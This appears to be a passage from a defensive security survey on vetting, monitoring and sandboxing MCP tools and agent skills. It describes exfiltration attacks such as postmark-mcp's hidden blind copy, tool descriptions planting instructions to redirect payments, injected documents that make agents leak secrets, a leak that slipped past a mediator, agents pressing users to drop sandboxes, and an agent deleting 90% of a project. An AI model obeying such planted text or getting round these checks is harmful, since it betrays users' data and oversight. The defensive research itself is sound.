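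The hash also has to cover the libraries the package uses. The package information for postmark-mcp lists five, with entries such as ^4.0.5, which lets npm install any later release of version 4. Pinning only the package would still allow all five to change. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library.

A hash detects changes only in what it covers. A hash of the tool's definition would reveal the rewritten description in the example from *MCP-38* but not the change to postmark-mcp, which left the definition as it was.

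Even a hash of all the local code does not cover code that the tool fetches while running. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main functions from an outside host, where an attacker replaces them after the server has been approved. Outside services can also change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called the tools of 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, with every version pinned. Seven of the 59 tools changed their answers, three of them after the researchers had reinstalled the same versions. A changed answer may be harmless, but it shows that pinning a version does not guarantee fixed behaviour.

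A pinned tool receives no security fixes. Pinning can also preserve a malicious version, as it would for anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.16. A client should therefore regularly check its pinned tools against a public list of known problems. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. The entry appeared on 26 September, at least nine days after that version.

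### Checking each update

A pinned tool needs a new check before the user accepts an update. Users cannot leave this check to the official MCP registry. When Errico and colleagues wrote, the registry required suppliers to prove they owned a code repository or web domain, but it did not require a code review.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often the registry's records changed between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed in some way. About three quarters of servers' records never changed during the study, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. If a user's 20 servers behaved like the registry as a whole, two or three of their records would change in a month.

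Bharti found that re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had changed their description before, and new servers had no history. Bharti recommends re-checking a server whenever the hash of its description changes, and regularly checking the whole registry. The study covers only the registry's records, not the tools that running servers offer to clients, so it does not show how often the tools themselves change.

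A reviewer can judge an update by comparing the profiles of the old and new versions, which is usually easier than judging one profile alone. This is the comparison for sendEmail, based on the code that Snyk published:

```text
                   version 1.0.15     version 1.0.18
Tool definition    name, arguments    same
Host contacted     Postmark           same
Recipients         "to" argument      "to" argument,
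                                      fixed address at giftshop.club
```

A fixed blind-copy address might be innocent, since some companies archive all outgoing mail this way. It is much more suspicious when an update adds it without changing the tool's definition. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. Comparing versions also removes the start-up noise they share, and it often leaves little to review because, at least among Go packages, few updates add a capability.

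The comparison works only if the profiles are detailed enough. If both profiles list only "uses the network", they will match even if the tool's use of the network has changed. The tester should also give both versions the same inputs and the same replies from stand-in services.

Comparing versions does not reveal harm that was already in the first one, so the first version needs a full check. A supplier could also spread a harmful change over several updates that each look harmless, so the reviewer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that received a full check.

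### Remote servers

Pinning a version locally does not fix what a remote server runs, because the supplier can replace the server's program at any time without the user installing anything. The tester cannot trace the program's system calls and often has no source code. Even if the supplier publishes the code, the server may be running something else. The tester therefore has to rely on the declaration and the server's replies to probes, which are test calls.

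Chen and colleagues developed ProbeID to detect when a tool has changed or been replaced but its description has stayed the same. While the tool is trusted, ProbeID calls it on many valid inputs and saves the answers. Later it secretly chooses some of these inputs at random, calls the tool again and compares the new answers with the saved ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, ProbeID does not confirm the tool's identity.

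As with mock runs, rare differences are easy to miss. If a changed tool gives different output for 1 in 100 inputs, 32 random probes will all miss the change about 72% of the time.

In one test with ten replaced tools, an exact comparison with at least 64 probes rejected eight of them every time. The other two always passed because they differed only on inputs outside the saved probes. In another test, replaced tools affected 15 of an agent's 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The agent's success rate stayed the same, so counting completed tasks would not have revealed the problem.

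Chen and colleagues point out that probes cannot detect a tool that sends data elsewhere but gives the same answers. A remote version of postmark-mcp would therefore have passed, because the extra line did not change the message number, intended recipient or subject in its reply.

A probe of a remote server is a real call, so testing a tool that deletes records requires a test account with records nobody needs. But the standard allows a server to offer different tools to users with different permissions, so results from a test account may not apply to the user's own account.

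Another service sometimes keeps a useful record of what a remote tool did. If the tool sends mail through the user's Postmark account, the account's log may show the extra recipients. Snyk and Koi advised users of postmark-mcp to search their e-mail logs for copies sent to the author's domain, though such a search can reveal the theft only after it has happened.

### Servers on the public internet

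In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) examined MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 such servers. Padilla tested 414 of them by sending calls and examining the replies. The other 226 rejected the first requests, returned replies that did not follow the protocol, or had gone offline.

The tests led to 68 reports of security flaws. In one server, a tool for fetching web pages accepted any address. Padilla gave it the internal address from which programs on Amazon's cloud computers can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address, which suggests that the server tried to connect. The developer later limited the tool to approved addresses. A tester can learn about a remote tool's behaviour this way without its code, though a delay is less direct evidence than a trace.

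Padilla also found 687 tools that, judging largely by their names or descriptions, could run shell commands on servers that did not require a login. Of the 414 servers tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program limited access to an account. Some of these used fixed keys instead. Padilla tested only servers that did not require a login, so the percentage does not apply to remote servers in general.

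The servers also came and went quickly:

| Scan results | Servers |
|---|---|
| Confirmed on 21 July | 464 |
| No longer reachable on 24 July | 193 |
| Still reachable on 24 July | 271 |
| Newly found on 24 July | 25 |
| Confirmed on 24 July | 296 |

Padilla attributes the disappearances mainly to temporary deployments, such as experiments and automated software tests. Some of the 193 servers may have been offline only briefly. A server may also return at a new address with the same flaw, so a profile tied to a web address may be lost even though the program is still in use.

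### Remote attestation

The Brown University design needs remote attestation to prove that a server is running the code the analyser examined. A component in the server, such as a security chip, hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that only that component holds. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the examined program.

Attestation would make a remote tool more like a pinned local one. If the supplier of a remote e-mail tool added code that copied every message, the hash would change and the client could stop using the tool until someone checked the new version. The results of source analysis and mock runs would also apply to the running program, provided its settings and outside services matched those in the check.

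However, attestation does not show that the program is safe. Someone with access to the source code still has to examine it. The hash identifies only the program file, so the examiner must also confirm that the file was built from that code, for example by compiling the code again and getting an identical file.

Even a program with the correct hash can send data to an outside service or download new instructions, and the proof does not cover what happens there. The client also has to trust the maker of the hardware. Adam and colleagues do not consider attacks that tamper with the server's machine or operating system.

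Large services run many copies of a server. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, any copy can answer any request, so a client would need proof that covers whichever copy handles each call.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (May 2026) describes a system in which the client checks a clearance statement before it admits a server, then allows only the tools on an approved list. "Attested" here means that the server was approved, and the statement does not prove which program is running. At publication, the developers had not yet added checks for whether a statement was still current or had been withdrawn, so a server could keep its clearance after its code had changed.

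## Combining the evidence into a decision

A permission system usually has several incomplete descriptions of the same tool, and they often conflict. The table shows what each form of evidence reveals about save_note. The trace covers one call without an attachment, and the mock runs cover calls with and without an attachment.

| Effect | Declaration | Trace | Mock runs | Source analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
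| (a) Write the note | Stated | New file in the notes folder | The same, with its contents | One new file there on every call |
| (b) Contact the statistics host | Not mentioned | A connection and 236 encrypted bytes | The message holds only the note's length | The message can never hold more than the length |
| (c) Read an attachment | An argument name hints at it | No sign | The file's contents go into the note | Any path the caller supplies |
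| (d) Run shell commands | Not mentioned | No sign | No sign | A search of all the code reports it, reachability analysis does not |

The source column is the fullest here because the code is short and available.

### Rules for conflicting evidence

Observing an undeclared effect, such as the message to stats.example.com, proves that the tool can produce that effect and that the supplier's declaration is incomplete. Later runs without the effect don't weaken this finding, because they show only that it doesn't happen every time. Even so, *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* treats such a mismatch as a measurement and not a verdict.

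The proof also requires that the tool caused the effect. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, an AI agent tried out almost all of 6,309 agent skills in a sandbox. The researchers added control runs for a smaller group of skills, and every control run included shell commands and reads of environment variables. These actions could not count as evidence about the skills, because the testing agent produced them anyway.

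An undeclared effect that appears only in the source code is a reason to look further, because it may be real, like (c), or unreachable, like (d). In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously in a sandbox, and reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than 4% of those flagged. *Beyond Maliciousness* found evidence that half of its skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. A reviewer who rejected skills on source evidence alone would exclude much of the marketplace.

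The next step is to search for an input that reaches the code, as MCP-FSD does. If the search fails, the profile should list the effect as unknown. *SkillConsist* similarly labels each match between a declared behaviour and one in the code as supported, contradicted or, if the evidence is incomplete, unknown. A permission system can withhold permission for an unknown effect without rejecting the tool.

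A tool may have an effect that doesn't appear in a trace or a mock run. The trace of save_note, for example, doesn't show effect (c), which is real. Only an analysis of all the code the tool could run can rule out an effect.

Counting how many scanners agree is a poor way to settle conflicts between them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, another scanner searches for risky code patterns, and SkillSpector uses a language model to look for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, so a rule that required two scanners to agree would discard most warnings. The marketplace's own automated review called 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. A scanner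 that raises no warning may not have examined the part of the skill where the problem lies.

### ToolGuardian's facts and rules

*ToolGuardian*, which Arun Ravindran and Saurabh Deochake published in July 2026, describes a system that turns such principles into rules a program can apply. The system gathers evidence in four tiers. The first uses the tool's description and documentation, the second adds system-call traces, the third adds mock runs, and the fourth adds source analysis. The system converts everything it finds into short statements, called facts, that share one vocabulary, so the same rules apply to every kind of evidence.

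The rules are in Answer Set Programming, a language for logical reasoning. The programmer lists facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out which conclusions follow. Here are two possible facts about save_note, with a rule that Ravindran and Deochake use to explain the notation:

```text
network_access(save_note).             % from the trace
capability(save_note, shell_exec).     % from a search of all the code

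deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and Tool stands for any tool. The rule denies every tool that can both run shell commands and use the network, so the solver derives deny(save_note). It could not do so without the second fact. A note-taking tool that does only what it is declared to do would therefore pass based on its traces but be denied because of a library function it never calls.

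Rules can also contain "not", so they can state a default, such as admitting a tool unless some rule denies it. The same facts and rules always give the same result, and a reviewer can see which rule produced it. ToolGuardian can reject a tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning, or admit it freely.

### More evidence, lower score

Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 16 tools. Eight were benign. The other eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools, which kept the original functions and descriptions but also, for example, sent database records to an outside host. The score counts only outright rejection as catching a malicious tool, and it treats restrictions and warnings as admission. It is an F1 score:

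```text
F1 = 2 × malicious rejected
     ÷ (2 × malicious rejected + benign rejected + malicious not rejected)
```

The counts behind the published scores are as follows.

| Evidence | Malicious rejected (of 8) | Benign rejected (of 8) | Benign restricted (of 8) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.56 |
| With traces | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| With mock runs | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.86 |
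| With source analysis | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0.82 |

The calculation is 12 ÷ (12 + 0 + 2) = 0.86 for the mock-run tier and 14 ÷ (14 + 2 + 1) = 0.82 for the source tier.

The malicious tools had the same descriptions as the originals, so the rules unsurprisingly rejected five of each group on the description alone. With traces, the rules still rejected five malicious tools, so the whole gain in the score came from no longer rejecting the five benign ones. Ravindran and Deochake instead attribute the gain to the additional risky activity that traces expose.

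Source analysis lowered the score because it revealed powerful features in benign tools as well as malicious ones. For example, the rules rejected a benign tool that lets an agent control a terminal because its code can start programs, execute code and capture the screen. With source analysis, the rules caught one more malicious tool but wrongly rejected two more benign ones. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found the same problem in a scan of 138,133 agent skills, where the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners.

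The policy admitted no benign tool without restriction at any tier. It treats unverified tools as untrusted by default and restricts even useful tools if they have risky abilities, such as starting programs or handling sensitive data while using the network. The benign group included shell tools, a database client and a GitHub client, and even the weather tool has to contact an outside service. The F1 score does not reflect the inconvenience to users, because restricting a benign tool counts as a correct decision.

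From the trace tier onwards, every malicious tool that was not rejected received a restriction or a warning. Most benign tools were restricted too, so a restriction alone does not distinguish malicious tools from benign ones. Whether the remaining malicious tools could still do harm depends on what the restriction blocks.

### How much the test can show

Eight tools in each group are too few to distinguish the last two tiers. The rules made 14 correct decisions out of 16 with mock runs and 13 with source analysis. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true accuracy reasonably compatible with these results, are 62% to 98% for mock runs and 54% to 96% for source analysis, so they overlap almost completely.

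Both tiers used the same tools, so they can be compared more directly. If source analysis reversed no earlier rejection, it changed only three decisions, one for the better and two for the worse. Three coin tosses always split two to one or three to zero, so this result is no evidence that either tier is better.

The mix of tools is also unrealistic because half of the test tools were malicious, compared with 157 of 98,380 skills, or about 16 in 10,000, in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. That figure may be too low, but if it is right, then at the source tier's rates the rules would reject 14 of the 16 malicious skills in every 10,000 and about 2,500 of the 9,984 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 rejected skills would be malicious.

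Ravindran and Deochake made the malicious variants themselves, and such tools may differ from those that real attackers write. This difference can greatly affect detection rates. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal detected 21.6% of the benchmark's 3,944 malicious skills, most of which researchers had generated, but 87.9% of the 703 found in public marketplaces. The marketplace sample is also biased, because 81% of those skills came from two accounts.

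The test also does not show that Answer Set Programming makes better decisions than the alternatives. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts to two other versions of the policy. One was a Python program with risk scores and thresholds, and the other was an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, with instructions. All three scored 0.86 with mock runs. With source analysis, the language model matched the Answer Set Programming rules, while the Python program rejected all eight malicious tools and five benign ones. The rules' advantage is that people can inspect them and get the same result every time. They can still be wrong or incomplete, as Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge.

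### Vetting a tool and authorising a call

Everything so far concerns vetting, which is deciding whether to admit a tool before it is used, when the task and the arguments are still unknown. Per-call authorisation happens later, when the agent requests a particular call. For save_note, the permission system can check the attachment path at that stage.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that this check must examine the operation that would actually run, the authenticated caller and the resource involved. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking before each call that a signed, unexpired permission covers the tool, its arguments and the type of operation.

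ToolGuardian's authorisation rules combine facts about a tool with facts about the task, such as whether it permits network access. Ravindran and Deochake tested them on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. The rules, the Python program and the language model all decided every scenario correctly. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, not how they would handle tasks that somebody else wrote. A confidence interval would not help, because the scenarios are not a random sample of real use.

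Ravindran and Deochake also removed parts of the Python program and of the language model's instructions, while keeping the facts the same.

| Version | Correct (of 20) | Safe scenarios blocked | Unsafe scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, complete | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without explicit rules | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Python program without rules on combinations | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Python program, simplified further | 12 | 2 | 6 |

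The language model's result is the most informative. The model had detailed facts about each tool, yet it blocked four safe scenarios when it had to work out the policy itself, so better evidence about tools doesn't remove the need for an explicit policy. The Python result is less surprising, since a program without rules on combinations will fail scenarios that test them. Ravindran and Deochake did not weaken the Answer Set Programming rules in the same way, so the test does not show which of those rules matter.

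### Acceptable tools that leak data together

One scenario uses two benign tools, one that reads records from a database and one that updates projects on GitHub. The database tool can't send the records out, and the GitHub tool has no access to them. In the simplified rules that Ravindran and Deochake print for this case, vetting admits both tools. The task also permits each call by itself. But if the agent reads customer records and then updates a project, the records may end up on an outside service.

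ToolGuardian blocks this workflow with a rule against reading sensitive data and later updating an external project, unless the task has an exception for such a transfer. The rule doesn't check whether the update contains any of the records, so an agent that reads the database and then marks an unrelated GitHub task as finished would also break it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* suggests something similar, a policy that allows, denies or flags each ordered pair of tools. Such a policy is easy to check, but with 20 tools it needs 400 entries, and the same decision applies to every use of a pair.

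A more precise method is to follow the data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a budget to every value, which is the set of destinations that the value may still reach. When a tool produces a new value from several others, the new value keeps only the destinations that all of them share and that the tool's manifest allows:

```text
budget(result) = allowed by the tool ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ budget(input 2) ∩ ...
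```

Suppose an agent may only display a salary spreadsheet to the user but may send public news anywhere. If it summarises the two together, it may display the summary but not e-mail it. No sequence of tool calls can add a destination that one of the inputs lacked. ChainCaps applies this rule in a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and passes on or blocks each call.

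A language model mixes everything it reads, so the proxy can't determine which input influenced a sentence the model writes. To be safe, ChainCaps applies the budgets of everything in the model's context, which causes false alarms in long sessions. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced the false-alarm rate from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult harmless scenarios.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five language models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the models still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used shell commands or scripts to move data where the proxy could not track it.

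These results depend on accurate information about each tool. ChainCaps takes it from manifests, which state where data may enter and leave. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages match 11, 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a good policy achieves little with a poor profile. ChainCaps also trusts the manifests, so a malicious tool could defeat it with a false manifest.

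Reviewers can look for some dangerous combinations of tools before anyone uses them. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) presents KnotScryer, which summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect, then uses the summaries to find risky links between skills. It considers only outputs that reach the agent's context or its working folder, because the agent can't pass on anything else.

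A single skill can also combine capabilities that are dangerous together. *Beyond Maliciousness* counted 397 skills with access to both credentials and the network, and 628 with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The paper recommends that marketplaces review these skills by hand, which is feasible because they are a small share of the 6,309 skills.

### Weighing the evidence with a language model

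ToolGuardian uses fixed rules to combine its evidence. In a November 2026 study, Truong-Le and colleagues leave the final decision to a language model. Their system looks for malicious agent skills and has three layers.

The static layer searches a skill's files for 58,674 suspicious text patterns. In the dynamic layer, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, while other programs record system calls, network traffic and file changes. The agent is told to skip dangerous steps and note what it skipped. In the agentic layer, a group of language models examines the skill and the evidence from the other two layers. One model plans the work, smaller ones investigate particular questions, and an evaluator gives a verdict, citing the evidence.

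Truong-Le and colleagues count an action as observed only if it appears in the system-call, network or file records. The sandbox agent's own report does not count, because it can be misleading. For example, if the agent writes that it refused to send a password to an outside host, that does not show that the skill sent one. The agent may have misread a harmless instruction or been referring to a security warning in the documentation. If the refused instruction does appear in the skill's files, it counts as evidence of dangerous intent.

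The dynamic layer's score reflects this distinction. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity, and the type of evidence determines how many of those points it keeps.

| Evidence | Weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's remark with no basis in the skill's files | 0.45 | At most 25 points |
| Instruction present in the skill's files | 0.70 | None |
| Dangerous instruction in the files that the agent blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 points |
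| Action recorded during the run | 1.00 | None |
| Action that several independent records confirm | 1.15 | None |

The threshold for a malicious result is 35 points, so one unsupported remark can't reach it, however alarming. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test how much their results depend on these weights.

They tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that they had not used to develop it. To measure what each layer contributed, they kept the same group of language models and varied the evidence the models received.

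| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's own content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox evidence helped most. Static findings alone made the models much less likely to classify a skill as malicious, so both false alarms and detections fell. Adding them to the sandbox evidence led to five more detections and no new false alarms. If static findings made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time, so this gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

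The study has more test cases than ToolGuardian, and its malicious skills come from existing collections. On the same skills, Cisco's Skill Scanner with a language model also detected 68 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 benign ones instead of five. The comparison is uneven because the Cisco scanner used a much smaller model and had no sandbox evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues also did not independently check the labels of the benign skills they took from a public list.

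One false alarm shows the weakness of leaving the verdict to language models. A skill called research-lookup includes an installation command that downloads and runs a script, and it uses a key to log in to an AI service. Its dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold. The final report listed the installation command both as harmless, with a confidence of 100, and as remote code execution, with a confidence of 92. It classified the skill as malware, with a score of 92.

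A reviewer who found such a contradiction in ToolGuardian could trace it to a rule and correct it. A language model's verdict may also change when nothing else has. *Beyond Maliciousness* also uses language models as judges, and when it rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict as before. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once in the sandbox and did not repeat the models' reasoning, so the stability of their verdicts is unknown.

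## From an inferred profile to an enforced limit

Fixed rules and language models will both sometimes misjudge a tool. If the profile is only a report, nothing stops behaviour that the reviewer missed, but if the permission system enforces the profile as a limit, a sandbox blocks every effect that the profile does not list. Restricted admission, which ToolGuardian assigned to most benign tools, depends on such a limit.

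### What happens to hidden behaviour

Let L be the set of effects that the sandbox permits, and let B again be everything the tool can do. When the tool runs, its effects must lie in both sets:

```text
possible effects in use = B ∩ L
```

Because L is a list that anyone can read, we know in advance the worst a tool can do, even though nobody knows all of B and the tool may be hostile. This answers the argument that tests cannot clear a hostile tool, because the limit works without anyone discovering the hidden part of B.

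Suppose mock runs of save_note led to the same limit as the manifest shown earlier, so the tool may read and write in the notes folder and contact stats.example.com. Now suppose the supplier is hostile and the tool behaved well only because it detected the test.

| What the tool tries on the user's machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the user's private key | Refused |
| Send the note to a second host | Refused |
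| Add a command to the terminal's startup file | Refused |
| Send the full text of the note to stats.example.com | Succeeds |
| Overwrite the user's older notes | Succeeds |

The first three attempts fail on any date and for any user, because the sandbox checks the effect regardless of what triggered it. Wan and colleagues' sandboxes can respond to a forbidden system call by returning an error or by killing the process. Returning an error is less disruptive, since a harmless tool may still work without the blocked effect.

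Enforcement also changes what a mistake in the profile does. Let N be the set of effects that the user's work needs:

```text
N − L    honest work that fails
L − N    room for misuse
```

When the profile is enforced, a call with an effect that the profile omits is refused instead of causing harm that nobody expects, and somebody can then correct the limit.

Users don't always correct a limit that is too narrow, and sometimes they remove it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked builds and test suites, and the agent's program then offered to run the command again without a sandbox. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off altogether. In another case, a user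 disabled protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Harm through a permitted channel

The last two rows of the table show the weak point of any limit, which is that a tool can do damage with permissions it already has. Most of the advertising malware that Handrick and colleagues failed to detect worked this way, since all its sensitive calls were ones the original app also made.

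Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, used an agent that worked on small programming projects to measure the problem. Some tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacks, a document in the project contained hostile instructions, such as an order to include a secret in the upload. The sandbox had no network access, so a program outside it, called a mediator, sent the agent's requests if the proposed calls passed a check.

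| Protection | Attack runs that did harm (of 36) | Harmless runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Check on each proposed call | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox without network | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with a mediator | 4 | 24 |
| Both, with a mediator that searches for secret lines | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator allowed the uploads again but also let some leaks through, because it checked each request's destination but not its contents. Searching for complete lines from secret files helped, but one attack got past the search in both of its runs by sending a secret value without the name that preceded it in the file.

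Singh and Srinivasa then tried a mediator that accepted only four exact messages. It blocked both attack runs but also blocked both honest uploads, because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break. Once the rule tolerated such differences in format, both honest uploads arrived and both attacks still failed. These last results come from 12 runs and 4 runs with one model, and the researchers wrote the tolerant rule after seeing the strict one fail.

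Because the mediator sees the call's arguments, an even stricter rule for save_note could require the message to contain one number, equal to the length of the note. The tool then could not control any part of the message. A looser rule that accepted any whole number below 10,000 would let the tool send about 13 bits per call, enough to leak a random eight-letter password in three calls.

A finer permission would also keep save_note from overwriting older notes, by letting it create files but change only those it created in the same call. Such a rule is much harder to write for an e-mail tool, because the body of a legitimate message can contain almost anything.

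### AgentBound

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to hold MCP servers to a manifest. They started with 16 uses of agents described in 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. With Apple's permission system for Mac computers as a guide, they removed entries that only make sense on a phone and merged others, then added a few that desktop programs need. The result has 18 capabilities:

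| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to the clipboard |

For each of 296 popular servers, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which GPT-5 merged into one. Of the merged manifests, 83.1% listed outgoing connections, 79.6% reading environment variables, 74.1% reading files and 49.3% writing files.

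Bühler and colleagues then sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and 74% of them got no reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests as correct and rejected 4, and another 4 were still under discussion. The published accuracy of 80.9% is therefore the share accepted among the 21 manifests that received a verdict. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't. One who replied pointed out that a server with permission to read files contacted only online services.

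As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. Many of these entries are easy, since few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model left out a capability that the researcher included, so most of its errors would block legitimate actions.

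The manifest only determines what a server may request. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders and hosts, although developers can list fixed addresses in advance. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks every address except those of the approved hosts. The container installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so code that runs during installation could contact any host. A flaw in Docker could also let a server escape the container.

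To test the limits, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tries to steal the user's private key. It succeeded without a sandbox. Without network access, it read the key but could not send it, and under the full limit it could not read the key either. They also tried 14 hostile or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight and blocked the parts of a ninth that needed files, commands or hosts outside its limit. One of the eight was the fake Google Maps tool, which could not reach the attacker's address.

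The other five attacks stayed within the limits or did not involve the computer's resources. In one, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments it made with a different tool. Another exploited a flaw in the database queries of a server that needed database access.

These tests show what an accurate limit can block, but they provide little evidence about manifests that a model derives from hostile code. The manifests for the four servers in one collection came from the harmless originals, and the researchers wrote the other ten by hand.

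AgentBound slows an operation such as reading a file by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Debian Linux. Starting a server takes roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer. Both delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

### What a tool can do and what it needs

A manifest written from the code describes what the tool can do. If a hostile supplier adds a second host to save_note, an accurate manifest will list that host, and a system that grants whatever the manifest lists will let the tool send stolen data there. The manifest doesn't show whether the tool needs the host, because that depends on the user's task.

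Aletheia looks for unneeded permissions by experiment, but it tests the instruction files that coding agents read, not tools. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and an instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a copying program and connect to a host. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once without each of them, starting each run from the original project. It then checks whether the function has its new name and still works. If it does in the run without the connection, the renaming did not need that permission.

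Aletheia also confirms that each removal reduces access. Removing permission to read one file has no effect if another permission covers the whole folder, so a successful run wouldn't show whether the tool needs that file.

In the evaluation, Aletheia flagged all 314 hostile instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Every run used the same renaming task, which needs so little that almost anything an attacker might request is unnecessary for it. This made it easier to catch every hostile file than it would be with tasks that need more. Shi and colleagues do not treat a flag as proof of malice, because a permission that is useless for one task may be necessary for another.

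A failed run does not prove that a permission is necessary either, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan. A reviewer also cannot always remove every unnecessary permission at once. For example, an agent with two editing programs can still work if one is removed, whichever one it is, but not if both are.

The result of the same experiment on save_note depends on how the tester defines success. Without the statistics host, the code saves the note and then stops with an error. The connection will seem unnecessary if the test looks for the note in the folder, but necessary if the test expects the reply "Note saved". The tester can resolve this by using a proxy to answer the statistics request with a fake success message. The tool then finishes normally, including its handling of the attachment, and the user loses nothing. If the permission system keeps that proxy in place during real use,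 it can leave stats.example.com out of L, and the evasive version can no longer send the text of the note to its supplier.

### Judging system calls as they happen

Coding agents are hard to limit in advance because their needs change with every task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that makes the difficult decisions at the moment of access. It pauses each relevant system call before the kernel carries it out, then allows or refuses it. Tether also works at the system-call level, but it first translates a whole command into abstract actions and then applies a written policy.

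AgentBouncer has 60 fixed rules for routine operations such as loading system libraries. If neither these rules nor an earlier decision covers a request, a language model judges it based on the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason. The model refuses anything unsafe, and it has to be more certain that a request is safe if the request is not clearly necessary. For example, it may let an agent change the terminal's startup file when the user wants a new folder on the search path for programs, but refuse the same change when the task is to update a README. For network traffic, a proxy supplies the address and contents of each web request.

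Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking an agent: hostile instructions, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned project. In one test, they also removed the language model, so AgentBouncer refused everything outside its fixed rules.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
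| Fixed rules only | 0% | 8.24% |

The limit in the bottom row is much too narrow. It blocked every attack, but it also blocked the agent's attempts to write its changes to files.

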